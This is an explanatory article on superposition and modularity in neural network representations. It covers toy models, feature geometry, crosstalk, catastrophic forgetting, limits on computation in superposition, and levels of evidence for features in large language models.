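# Superposition and modularity in neural network representations

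## What do superposition and modularity mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. Superposition and modularity both describe how a trained network arranges what it has learned. In superposition, the same units represent many unrelated pieces of information through overlapping patterns of activity. In a modular network, separate groups of units do separate jobs. A network can show both, because superposition is about how information is represented within a layer, while modularity is about how work is divided among groups of units. A network's arrangement affects how easily researchers can understand it and, probably, how much of its earlier learning it loses as it continues to learn.

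### Layers, units and training

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, with one number from each unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. A layer of two units outputs two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on paper. The output of a layer of 4,000 units is an arrow in 4,000 dimensions, and the geometry works the same way.

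Activations change with every input, but weights normally change only in training, usually by gradient descent. The training program runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number (the loss), works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this, often millions of times. The procedure doesn't assign jobs to units. Unless the designers built a division of labour into the network, any division develops through these small steps, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

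### Features, directions and the rotation example

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Many features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. The usual working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has a direction: a fixed pattern across the layer's units that stands for it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activation of a layer for an input x as a sum,

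a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

where φ₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁(x) is how strongly that feature is present. This is an assumption with a good deal of support, and it is not a truism. Even the word "feature" resists definition: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and did not fully commit to any of them.

A layer with two units might represent two features, "the text is in French" with the direction (1, 0) and "the text mentions a dog" with the direction (0, 1). A French text without dogs produces the activations (1, 0), an English text about a dog produces (0, 1), and a French text about a dog produces (1, 1). Later layers extract a feature through a readout, a set of weights applied to the units. Here the readout weights (1, 0) recover the French feature exactly, and each unit represents one feature.

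If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, French becomes (0.71, 0.71) and dog becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now rises for either feature, while the first rises for French and falls for dog. Both units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. But there is no superposition, because the directions are still at right angles and each feature can be read out exactly. A French text about a dog produces (0, 1.41), and a readout with weights (0.71, 0.71) returns 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the correct value for French, with no interference from dog. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse.

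Superposition requires overlapping directions. If we add a third feature, "the text is a recipe", to the first layout, its direction must overlap with at least one of the others, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If we place it at (0.71, 0.71), an English recipe with no dog in it gives 0.71 on the French readout. This false signal is called crosstalk. Worse, a French text about a dog produces (1, 1), which lies exactly along the recipe direction. If all three features are sparse, however, such coincidences are rare, and a suitable decoder can nearly always identify which feature is present. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to a stated tolerance. Elhage and colleagues define superposition more simply as having more features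 than dimensions, which is the typical case.

Allocated capacity measures how exclusively a feature holds its direction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives zero for directions at right angles. In both two-feature layouts, each feature has a capacity of 1. Adding the recipe lowers French and dog to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and the recipe has a capacity of 1/2. The three capacities add up to about 1.83, and the total cannot exceed 2, the number of dimensions, for any choice of directions. A feature with a capacity below 1 has no perfect linear readout, as Masip and colleagues point out, though a non-linear decoder may still do well.

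Superposition therefore implies polysemantic units, but a polysemantic unit does not by itself show that any directions overlap. If a layer holds more features than units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature, since every direction has to involve some unit. A polysemantic unit shows even less in layers where no non-linear function acts on the units one by one, because someone could rotate the whole layer and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior. This is why Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers whose architecture makes the individual units special. Here "unit" and "neuron" both mean one number in a layer's output.

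### Structural and functional modules

A module is a group of units identified by either their connections or their function. In a structural module, the units are densely connected to one another and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes such groups as the target of methods that partition a network. A functional module matters for one family of tasks and little for others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats this as a matter of degree: a system has some functional specialization if a function consistently uses only part of it, and counts as modular when the specialization is very pronounced. The standard test for functional modules is ablation, in which researchers silence or replace the activity of chosen units and see which abilities get worse.

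A network's wiring can be clearly modular even when its parts do not specialize in different functions. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes a network built from two densely connected halves of 100 units each, with each half given its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed. Each half could therefore specialize in its own digit and pass the other half a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the share of possible connections between the halves, from all of them down to one in each direction. They measured structural modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance and cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. At a Q of 0.35, which by their formula corresponds to roughly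 18% of the possible cross-connections, the halves showed little or no functional specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections remained. This was a toy task, and the threshold may well be different in other networks, but the result shows that structural and functional modules need separate evidence.

Functional modules can also emerge in networks designed without structural ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the units that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models. Tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning relied on largely distinct sets of units, and ablation supported this division.

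Such groups can have superposition inside them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had already described such an arrangement for the brain in *Distributed Representations* (1986), with mental images and sentence structures in different modules, and two different images as alternative patterns over the same units. They called it "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Two kinds of reuse

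A unit may take part in several tasks for either of two reasons. The tasks may need the same feature. For example, a network that represents "the text is in French" can use that feature to translate, correct spelling and choose the language of a reply, so all three tasks depend on the same direction. Alternatively, the tasks may need unrelated features that happen to occupy the same units, as French and recipes did above.

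*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible case of the first kind. In a map of a small language model's units, groups labelled "Linguistics" and "Translation" often lay at the boundaries between other groups, which the paper interprets as a sign of core abilities that several domains use. Position on a map is weak evidence for that interpretation. Ablation alone would not be enough either, because if silencing a unit harms both translation and cookery, the two tasks could rely on a shared feature or on separate features that happen to use the same unit. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the directions that represent the features.

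Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart saw that the same mechanism causes both the good and the bad effects of sharing. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas is similar to its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes also strengthen its prediction that gorillas like onions. This generalization is usually helpful. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is harmful and is called interference. Storing each item as a pattern perpendicular to all the others would prevent interference, but it would also remove the automatic generalization.

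### Crosstalk and learning interference

"Interference" can mean two things. Crosstalk happens while the network is running, when one active feature adds a false signal to the reading of another without changing the weights. Learning interference happens when training the network on one thing changes its behaviour on another, because both use some of the same weights.

The recipe example shows the difference in numbers. With readout weights of (1, 0), a French text gives 1 and a recipe gives a false 0.71. That error stays the same as long as the weights do. Now suppose we train this readout on English recipes alone until it gives 0 for them. Gradient descent moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5). This removes the crosstalk from recipes, but it also halves the output for a French text from 1 to 0.5, even though no training example contained French.

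Overlap makes this sort of damage possible because an update that strengthens one direction may disturb another, as *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) also notes. But learning interference can also occur without crosstalk. Training can rotate a feature's direction while keeping it at right angles to all the others. If the later layers keep their old readout, they will misread the feature even though it is still well stored. Masip and colleagues distinguish this misreading from a loss of capacity because realigning the readout can repair the misreading, but no later layer can restore capacity that a feature has lost.

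Learning interference matters most in continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and the aim is to add new abilities while keeping the old ones. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. It can happen even when the network has room for both the old and new tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates that the same network can learn both when training interleaves them. Replay applies this by mixing earlier examples into later training.

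### From distributed representations to interpretability

Researchers have argued over shared units for about four decades. In 1986 Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted local representations, which give each entity its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They knew that storing a new item might damage old ones, but they expected the damage to be modest because learning would change many weights very slightly, and the effects on unrelated patterns would mostly cancel out.

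Experiments soon contradicted this. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1, and then 17 in which one of the numbers was 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within one to five rounds of training on the second set, correct answers on the first fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more rounds and to zero by the fifteenth round. French credits the discovery to them and Roger Ratcliff, who found similar losses in other networks of the period.

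In an earlier paper, *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), Robert French claimed that catastrophic forgetting follows directly from overlapping representations and that less overlap would mean less forgetting. He measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging across units, so the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) score 0.3. This measures shared activity, which is not quite the same as the angle between feature directions. He argued that a look-up table has no overlap and forgets nothing but cannot generalize, so he tried to reduce overlap without eliminating it. He also linked forgetting to older research on crosstalk, which had dealt with memories filled close to their limit. He called forgetting in the standard networks of his day "crosstalk with a vengeance"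 because a single new item could wreck everything learned before, even when there was plenty of room left.

In 2022, superposition became a central problem in another field, interpretability, where researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. To do this, they need to break the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the idea of superposition was not new, and showed that it occurred in small networks whose features they had specified. They suggested that it might explain why units with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, though they are fairly common in some vision networks.

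If researchers knew that each unit stood for one feature, they could label the units one by one. If the features were only rotated, they would only need to find the right set of perpendicular directions, at most as many as there are units. Under superposition, the number of directions is unknown and may be far larger than the number of units, and researchers have to estimate the directions from the network's activations or weights. A functional module lets a researcher study one ability largely apart from the rest, or switch it off with little effect on the others. When unrelated features share units, silencing those units to remove one ability may damage several more. Superposition also makes a failed search for a feature hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout can do poorly on a feature that a non-linear decoder recovers almost perfectly, so a low linear score doesn't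 prove that the network fails to represent the feature.

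## How can a network store and compute more features than it has units?

A layer can store more features than it has units if only a few features are active at a time and a non-linear step removes most of the crosstalk between them. The clearest demonstrations come from small artificial networks, where researchers know every feature because they generated the data. A network can also use shared units to compute new features, but the known limits on computation are much tighter than those on storage, and researchers disagree about when training produces such computation.

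### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and rebuild the list on the other side. Let d be the number of features and m the smaller number of units in the narrow layer. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Every number is zero with a fixed probability, which sets the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

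h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights whose column i is the direction φᵢ of feature i, so h is the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier. To read feature i back, the network multiplies h by the same direction φᵢ (this is what Wᵀ does), adds a bias and applies the ReLU. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to pass 20 features through five units, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When the features were dense, meaning almost never zero, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. A version without the final ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network began to store extra features as sparsity rose, placing them in pairs with exactly opposite directions. The less important features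 were paired first and the most important ones later. At still higher sparsity, other geometric arrangements replaced the pairs. A network with 80 features and 20 units behaved similarly.

### Two features in one unit

The smallest possible case, with one unit and two independent features, shows why the ReLU matters so much. Shi and colleagues work through this case with each feature equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

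One option is to store the first feature exactly and always output 0 for the second. This gives a squared error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, so the average error is p.

The other option is to store the features as opposites, with weights of 1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, h is 1 or −1 and both estimates are correct. The decoder fails only when both are active, because they cancel and both estimates are 0. That happens with probability p² and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the average error is 2p².

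With p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives an error of 0.05, and storing the two as opposites gives an error of 0.005. Storing them as opposites is better whenever p is below 1/2. This comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature, because it assumes the decoder guesses 0 for the dropped feature. Guessing the feature's average, p, lowers the error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and storing the two as opposites is then better only when p is below 1/3. The difference hardly matters for sparse features.

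We can also ask what share of a feature's variance the decoder accounts for, a score known as R². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p) and the ReLU decoder's average error on it is p², so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. No linear decoder can exceed 1/2, however rare the features are, because each feature contributes exactly half of the variance of h. The best linear decoder therefore leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, for a total error of p(1 − p). Dropping one feature and guessing its average gives the same error, so a linear decoder gains nothing from the overlap.

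Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances, using features that could take any value between 0 and 1. The second feature ended up in one of three states: ignored, stored as the opposite of the first, or stored alone in the unit. The boundaries between these states were sharp because, although the loss of each arrangement changes smoothly as the features become sparser, the best arrangement switches where two of the loss curves cross. Shi and colleagues mention that Tom McGrath, in a calculation published alongside the original work, found another state in the version without a bias. When both features are important and not very sparse, their weights can settle near the same positive value, and the unit's value then doesn't show which feature is present.

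Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found an exact condition for features to share dimensions in a related model, which has a quadratic loss and independent features whose average is zero. The condition depends on kurtosis, a feature's average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. When it is above 3, the value for a bell curve, very important features get a dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share. When it is below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. A feature that is 1 or −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of 1/p, so its kurtosis exceeds 3 when it is active less than a third of the time. These results describe the best possible solution to one particular problem, which training doesn't always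 find.

### Crosstalk and the least possible overlap

With more features, crosstalk comes from many directions at once. When the network reads feature i by multiplying h by φᵢ, it gets

φᵢ·h = (φᵢ·φᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ)xⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the crosstalk. Every other active feature adds to the crosstalk in proportion to its overlap with feature i.

If all d directions have length 1, their total squared overlap, counted over every ordered pair of different features, is at least d(d − m)/m. To see why, let tₖ be the sum of the squared weights that all the features place on unit k. Each direction has a squared length of 1, so t₁ to tₘ add up to d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal d/m, so it is at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The total of all squared overlaps, including each direction's overlap with itself, equals the sum of the squared entries of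 WWᵀ. The numbers tₖ are the diagonal entries of that matrix, so this total is also at least d²/m. Subtracting the d self-overlaps, each of which is 1, leaves at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

Five directions in a plane must therefore have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon achieves this minimum. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.309, and two others at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.809. The squared overlaps for each direction add up to 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5, which gives 7.5 for all five. The allocated capacity of each feature is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

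We can improve the arrangement of the French, dog and recipe features from the earlier example in the same way. Placing the recipe direction halfway between the other two gave a total squared overlap of 2, against a minimum of 1.5, and capacities that added up to 1.83. If we instead space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, every overlap becomes −1/2 and the total squared overlap falls to 1.5. Each feature then has a capacity of 2/3, so the capacities add up to the maximum of 2.

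Negative overlaps have another advantage, which is that a ReLU removes the negative readings they produce. With the even spacing, a French text that is neither a recipe nor about a dog gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. A French text about a dog gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder identifies the right features at half their strength. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as it does when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with red, green and blue placed at these angles in a plane. A dark red and a medium salmon, which contains all three colours, land on the same point.

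In the pentagon, some crosstalk is positive, so the ReLU alone can't remove it. One active feature produces a false reading of 0.309 on each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.309 would remove both false readings, but it would also reduce the true reading to 0.691. Elhage and colleagues found that training produces a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions to make up for the lost signal.

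A linear decoder can use neither remedy. It can reduce its error by using readout weights that differ from the feature directions, but Shi and colleagues show that overlap still gives no advantage. When d uncorrelated features with zero mean and equal variance σ² are stored in m units, any linear readout has an error of at least (d − m)σ². In the pentagon, the best linear readout has an error of 3σ², compared with 7.5σ² for a readout along the feature directions. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three also gives an error of 3σ². This matches the two-feature case and what Elhage and colleagues saw when they trained networks without the ReLU.

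Crosstalk can leave a network vulnerable to attack even when the decoder handles normal inputs well. An attacker can corrupt the reading of one feature by making tiny changes to many others, chosen so that their false signals add up. Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks on their toy networks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains similar weaknesses in practical networks, for which there are other good explanations.

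### Polygons and other shapes

To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a 30-dimensional layer to represent 400 equally important, equally sparse features. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network used almost exactly half a dimension for each feature it stored, because it arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The share of a dimension given to individual features clustered around a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular geometric shape.

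| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how mutually repelling electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. Training the toy model is a similar problem when features are very sparse, because the main task is then to spread the directions out so that a single active feature causes as little crosstalk as possible. It is more surprising that flat and three-dimensional shapes appear in a space of 30 dimensions. The network divided the space into small blocks at right angles to one another and put a separate shape in each. Features in different blocks don't interfere with one another, which limits how many false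 signals can add up on any one feature.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that if the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the features must fall into separate groups, each of which covers its own dimensions evenly (a "tight frame"). In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an opposite pair along a third dimension. The first three features have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, for a total of 3. The theorem covers all the shapes in the original experiments. It assumes that the network uses its full capacity, which Ivanov and colleagues observed in trained toy models.

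The shapes can change abruptly when the features change. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features in a pentagon and varied how often one of them was active. When it became more common, the other directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer to it, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. The collapse again happened because two loss curves crossed.

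Larger networks may not contain pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and later work supports their caution. According to Shi and colleagues, the quadratic loss studied by Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms many small shapes. The more general finding, that rare features share dimensions when a non-linear decoder can separate them, depends less on these details.

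### Why co-occurrence matters

In the two-feature example, the decoder failed only when both features were active. If the two never occur together, storing them as opposites causes no error, even if each is active nearly half the time. If they always occur together, the same arrangement loses both every time, giving an error of 2p, which is worse than dropping one. Sparsity helps mainly because independent features that are individually rare are very rarely active together. Features that exclude one another can overlap with the least error, because they are never active together and the ReLU can remove the negative crosstalk that remains.

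Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks followed this pattern, tending to represent mutually exclusive features in opposite directions and co-occurring features at right angles where there was room. In a larger network with two sets of co-occurring features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. When there wasn't enough room, the network placed co-occurring features close together, so that they reinforced each other's readings instead of cancelling. With even less room, it merged them and stored only their combined strength. For example, six very sparse features in three co-occurring pairs formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction.

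A polysemantic unit is therefore likely to combine features that seldom appear in the same input. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, and contrast this with overlap that reflects a real relationship. For instance, a network might represent the days of the week in a shared plane because their cyclic order is useful, and separating the seven directions completely would lose that information. Shi and colleagues describe related experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026), in which crosstalk between correlated features helped the network reconstruct them, so not every overlap should be treated as noise.

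### Polysemantic units without a shortage of room

The basic toy model applies no non-linear function to its narrow layer, so the individual units there have no special role. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, features began to line up with units. In networks with ten features and five units, sparse features shared units, while denser ones tended to have a unit each. Some networks contained both shared and dedicated units. The shared, or polysemantic, units arose because the networks stored more features than they had units.

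Features can also come to share a unit by chance, even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarize, studied networks of this kind. Because training starts from random weights, some features happen to have their strongest initial connection to the same unit. Noise during training, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can preserve this sharing instead of moving one of the features to an unused unit. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained networks.

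Features could share a unit by chance even when a network has far more units than features. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 units at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a unit (4,950 pairs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance). Doubling the number of units would only halve the expected number of shared pairs. A polysemantic unit, one that represents several features, is therefore weak evidence that a network had too few units, and widening the network may not get rid of all such units.

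### How many features can be active at once?

If directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of units. Storage is therefore usually limited more by how many features are active at the same time than by the total number of candidate features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before decoding fails, using a decoder of the same form as the toy model's, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and features that are either 0 or 1. They required only that the output be positive for exactly the active features. With m units and d features, if features are active at random and their directions are well spread, the decoder succeeds on nearly all inputs with up to roughly m/log d active features. The limit drops to roughly √m if the decoder must succeed on every possible combination. When features far outnumber units, at least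 one pair of directions must overlap by about 1/√m. In a layer of 10,000 units that overlap is 0.01, so 100 active features could produce a false signal as strong as a true one if all their crosstalk had the same sign. In random combinations, positive and negative crosstalk mostly cancel.

Shi and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues (2026) proved a similar limit for linear readouts. The limit concerns how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover all d features, to within an error ε, whenever at most k of them are active. A width proportional to k² log d/ε² is enough, and for small k no design can do much better than k². Squaring the number of candidate features therefore only doubles the required width, while doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. Slower decoders that search for the smallest set of features consistent with each activation pattern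 need a width of only about k log(d/k). But each layer of a network begins with a linear map, so the k² figure is probably more relevant when a layer has to use many stored features at once.

This is consistent with the finding that linear decoders gain nothing from overlap in the toy model, because the two results use different measures of error. The toy-model finding concerns average error relative to each feature's variance, which is very small for a rare feature. Garg and colleagues limit the absolute error of each reading when few features are active. A false signal of 0.1 on a feature that is almost always zero may be harmless by their standard but large relative to the feature's variance.

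### Computing with shared units

So far the network has only reproduced its inputs, but a useful network also has to compute new features, such as "the text is a French recipe", from the ones it already has. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which turns both 3 and −3 into 3. Two units can compute it for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and training a network with three features and six units produced exactly this solution. They then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 units. When the features were dense, each unit handled one feature, but when they were sparse, features shared units and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had units.

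In one of the methods the network used, a unit takes the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −1/2, then passes its activation to the first output with a weight of 1/2 and to the second with a weight of 2. If the first feature is 1, the unit's activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second receives a false signal of 4. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives a false signal of only 1/4. Nearly all of the crosstalk therefore goes from the first feature to the second output. Another unit strongly suppresses the second output whenever the first feature is positive, which makes the false signal negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

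Theoretical work has focused on the logical AND because its answer is either yes or no. One ReLU unit can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Computing the AND of every pair of features is called Universal-AND, and with one unit per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 units. As *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains, a network with far fewer units than pairs can't calculate each AND separately, but if few inputs are active, it can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

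*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a network can compute more features than it has units. Each unit is connected to a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its selection are active. To check whether a text is both French and about a dog, the network averages the units connected to both features. Suppose there are 100 such units, and five of them are also connected to the recipe feature. A French text about a dog activates all 100 at a level of 1, so the average is 1. A French recipe without a dog activates only the five, so the average is 0.05. The correct answer is 0, but 0.05 is easy to tell from 1. If inputs are sparse and there are enough units, such errors stay below any chosen level.

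The number of units this requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the features arrive in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of their number, which is still far below the number of pairs. But these results describe what happens as networks become very large, and they don't translate into practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of the logarithm is already about 25 billion for a million features. For an allowed error of 0.1, the formula multiplies this by 100, which gives more units than there are pairs.

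In a deeper network, each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, so small errors can grow from layer to layer. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout to return each feature's value to within a small error on every input, because a detectable difference between "present" and "absent" isn't always enough for the next layer to compute an AND. They also insert layers that only correct errors. With these, they argue, a network of width m could imitate a sparse logical circuit about m^1.5 wide through many layers, for all but a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is only a sketch with draft supporting material.

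Random weights do almost as well. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. This is perhaps the most useful result for people who study trained networks, because it means that a researcher may be able to read "French and about a dog" from a layer's activations even if the network never learned that combination and later layers don't use it.

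### Limits on computing

The number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of units, but the number it can compute can't, at least if the network has to be adjustable to any task in a large family. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by counting the parameter settings such a network needs. For example, ten features can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and an architecture that can produce any of them needs a different parameter setting for each, which takes at least 22 bits. Similarly, specifying which pair of inputs each of d′ AND outputs should combine takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits. A network n units wide with a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network can compute at most about n²/log n features, or around 100,000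 for 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors.

The limit still holds if the network makes mistakes on some of the relevant inputs, as long as it is right on more than half. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, computing d′ ANDs with on the order of √d′ log d′ units. For features that take part in only a few ANDs, the network assigns each output a random group of units, sends both of that output's inputs to the group, and checks whether their sum exceeds 1. Overlap between the groups adds noise, so the next layer averages over each group and removes the noise that remains. The network handles features that take part in many ANDs differently. Its outputs are exact, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating errors. Its main weakness is that its size grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

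Hänni and colleagues' construction computes all the pairwise ANDs of d features, about d²/2 of them, with a width that grows only as √d, whereas Adler and Shavit's formula would require a width of more than 0.7d. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results don't conflict, because they concern different problems. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so no parameters are needed to specify it, and random connections are enough. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, and the weights have to store that list. The limit is probably the better guide to a network that learns many specific and arbitrary facts about the world, but it doesn't rule out very compact networks for tasks with a simple overall pattern.

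### Do trained toy models really compute in superposition?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Adler and Shavit report that Adler and colleagues (2025) looked for the shared-group design in small networks trained on sparse ANDs and found that it had emerged by itself. A second line of evidence is much less straightforward. It comes from three studies with a senior author in common, which Shi and colleagues describe.

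Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 units to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network achieved a lower loss than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had units.

Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network also had a connection that bypassed the 50 units and a fixed random encoding of the features. Together these changed the task, so that the correct output for each feature became its ReLU plus a small linear mixture of all the other features. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared, and further training of a network that had shown the advantage didn't bring it back. The advantage appears to have come from fitting the mixture, not from computing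 extra ReLUs. These were single training runs without error bars, and the full mechanism remains unexplained, but the original result is no longer good evidence for computation in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features and ignored the other half. When they raised the error to a higher power, such as the fourth, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. This makes sense because higher powers give large errors more weight relative to small ones. One error of 1 adds slightly more to the loss than ten errors of 0.3 when squared (1 against 0.9), but about twelve times as much when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.081).

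The network trained with the fourth power used five to seven units for each feature, and each unit served ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the units belonging to another, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This result is much stronger evidence than a low loss because it tests the proposed mechanism directly. The computation was only approximate, with outputs averaging about 81% of the correct size.

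Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the task and the loss in ways that nobody has fully worked out. Squared error was enough to make the original toy model store extra features and to make Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks share units, but on this closely related task it led the network to drop half of its functions.

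## How strong is the evidence that large trained models use superposition?

The evidence that large language models use superposition is mostly indirect. Researchers don't have a list of a large model's features to check its directions against, as they do for a toy network whose features they chose. The evidence that directions overlap is strongest at the output, where researchers can read the directions off the weights. In the middle of a model, they have found many directions that carry a recognizable meaning and affect behaviour, but they can't yet show that these are the features the model uses, or say how many features it has.

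### Six levels of claim

Researchers can mean very different things when they say they have found a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, illustrated here with a feature for French text.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder uses the activations to predict whether a text is French, and does better than a guess that ignores them |
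| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The researchers have found the feature's actual direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it |

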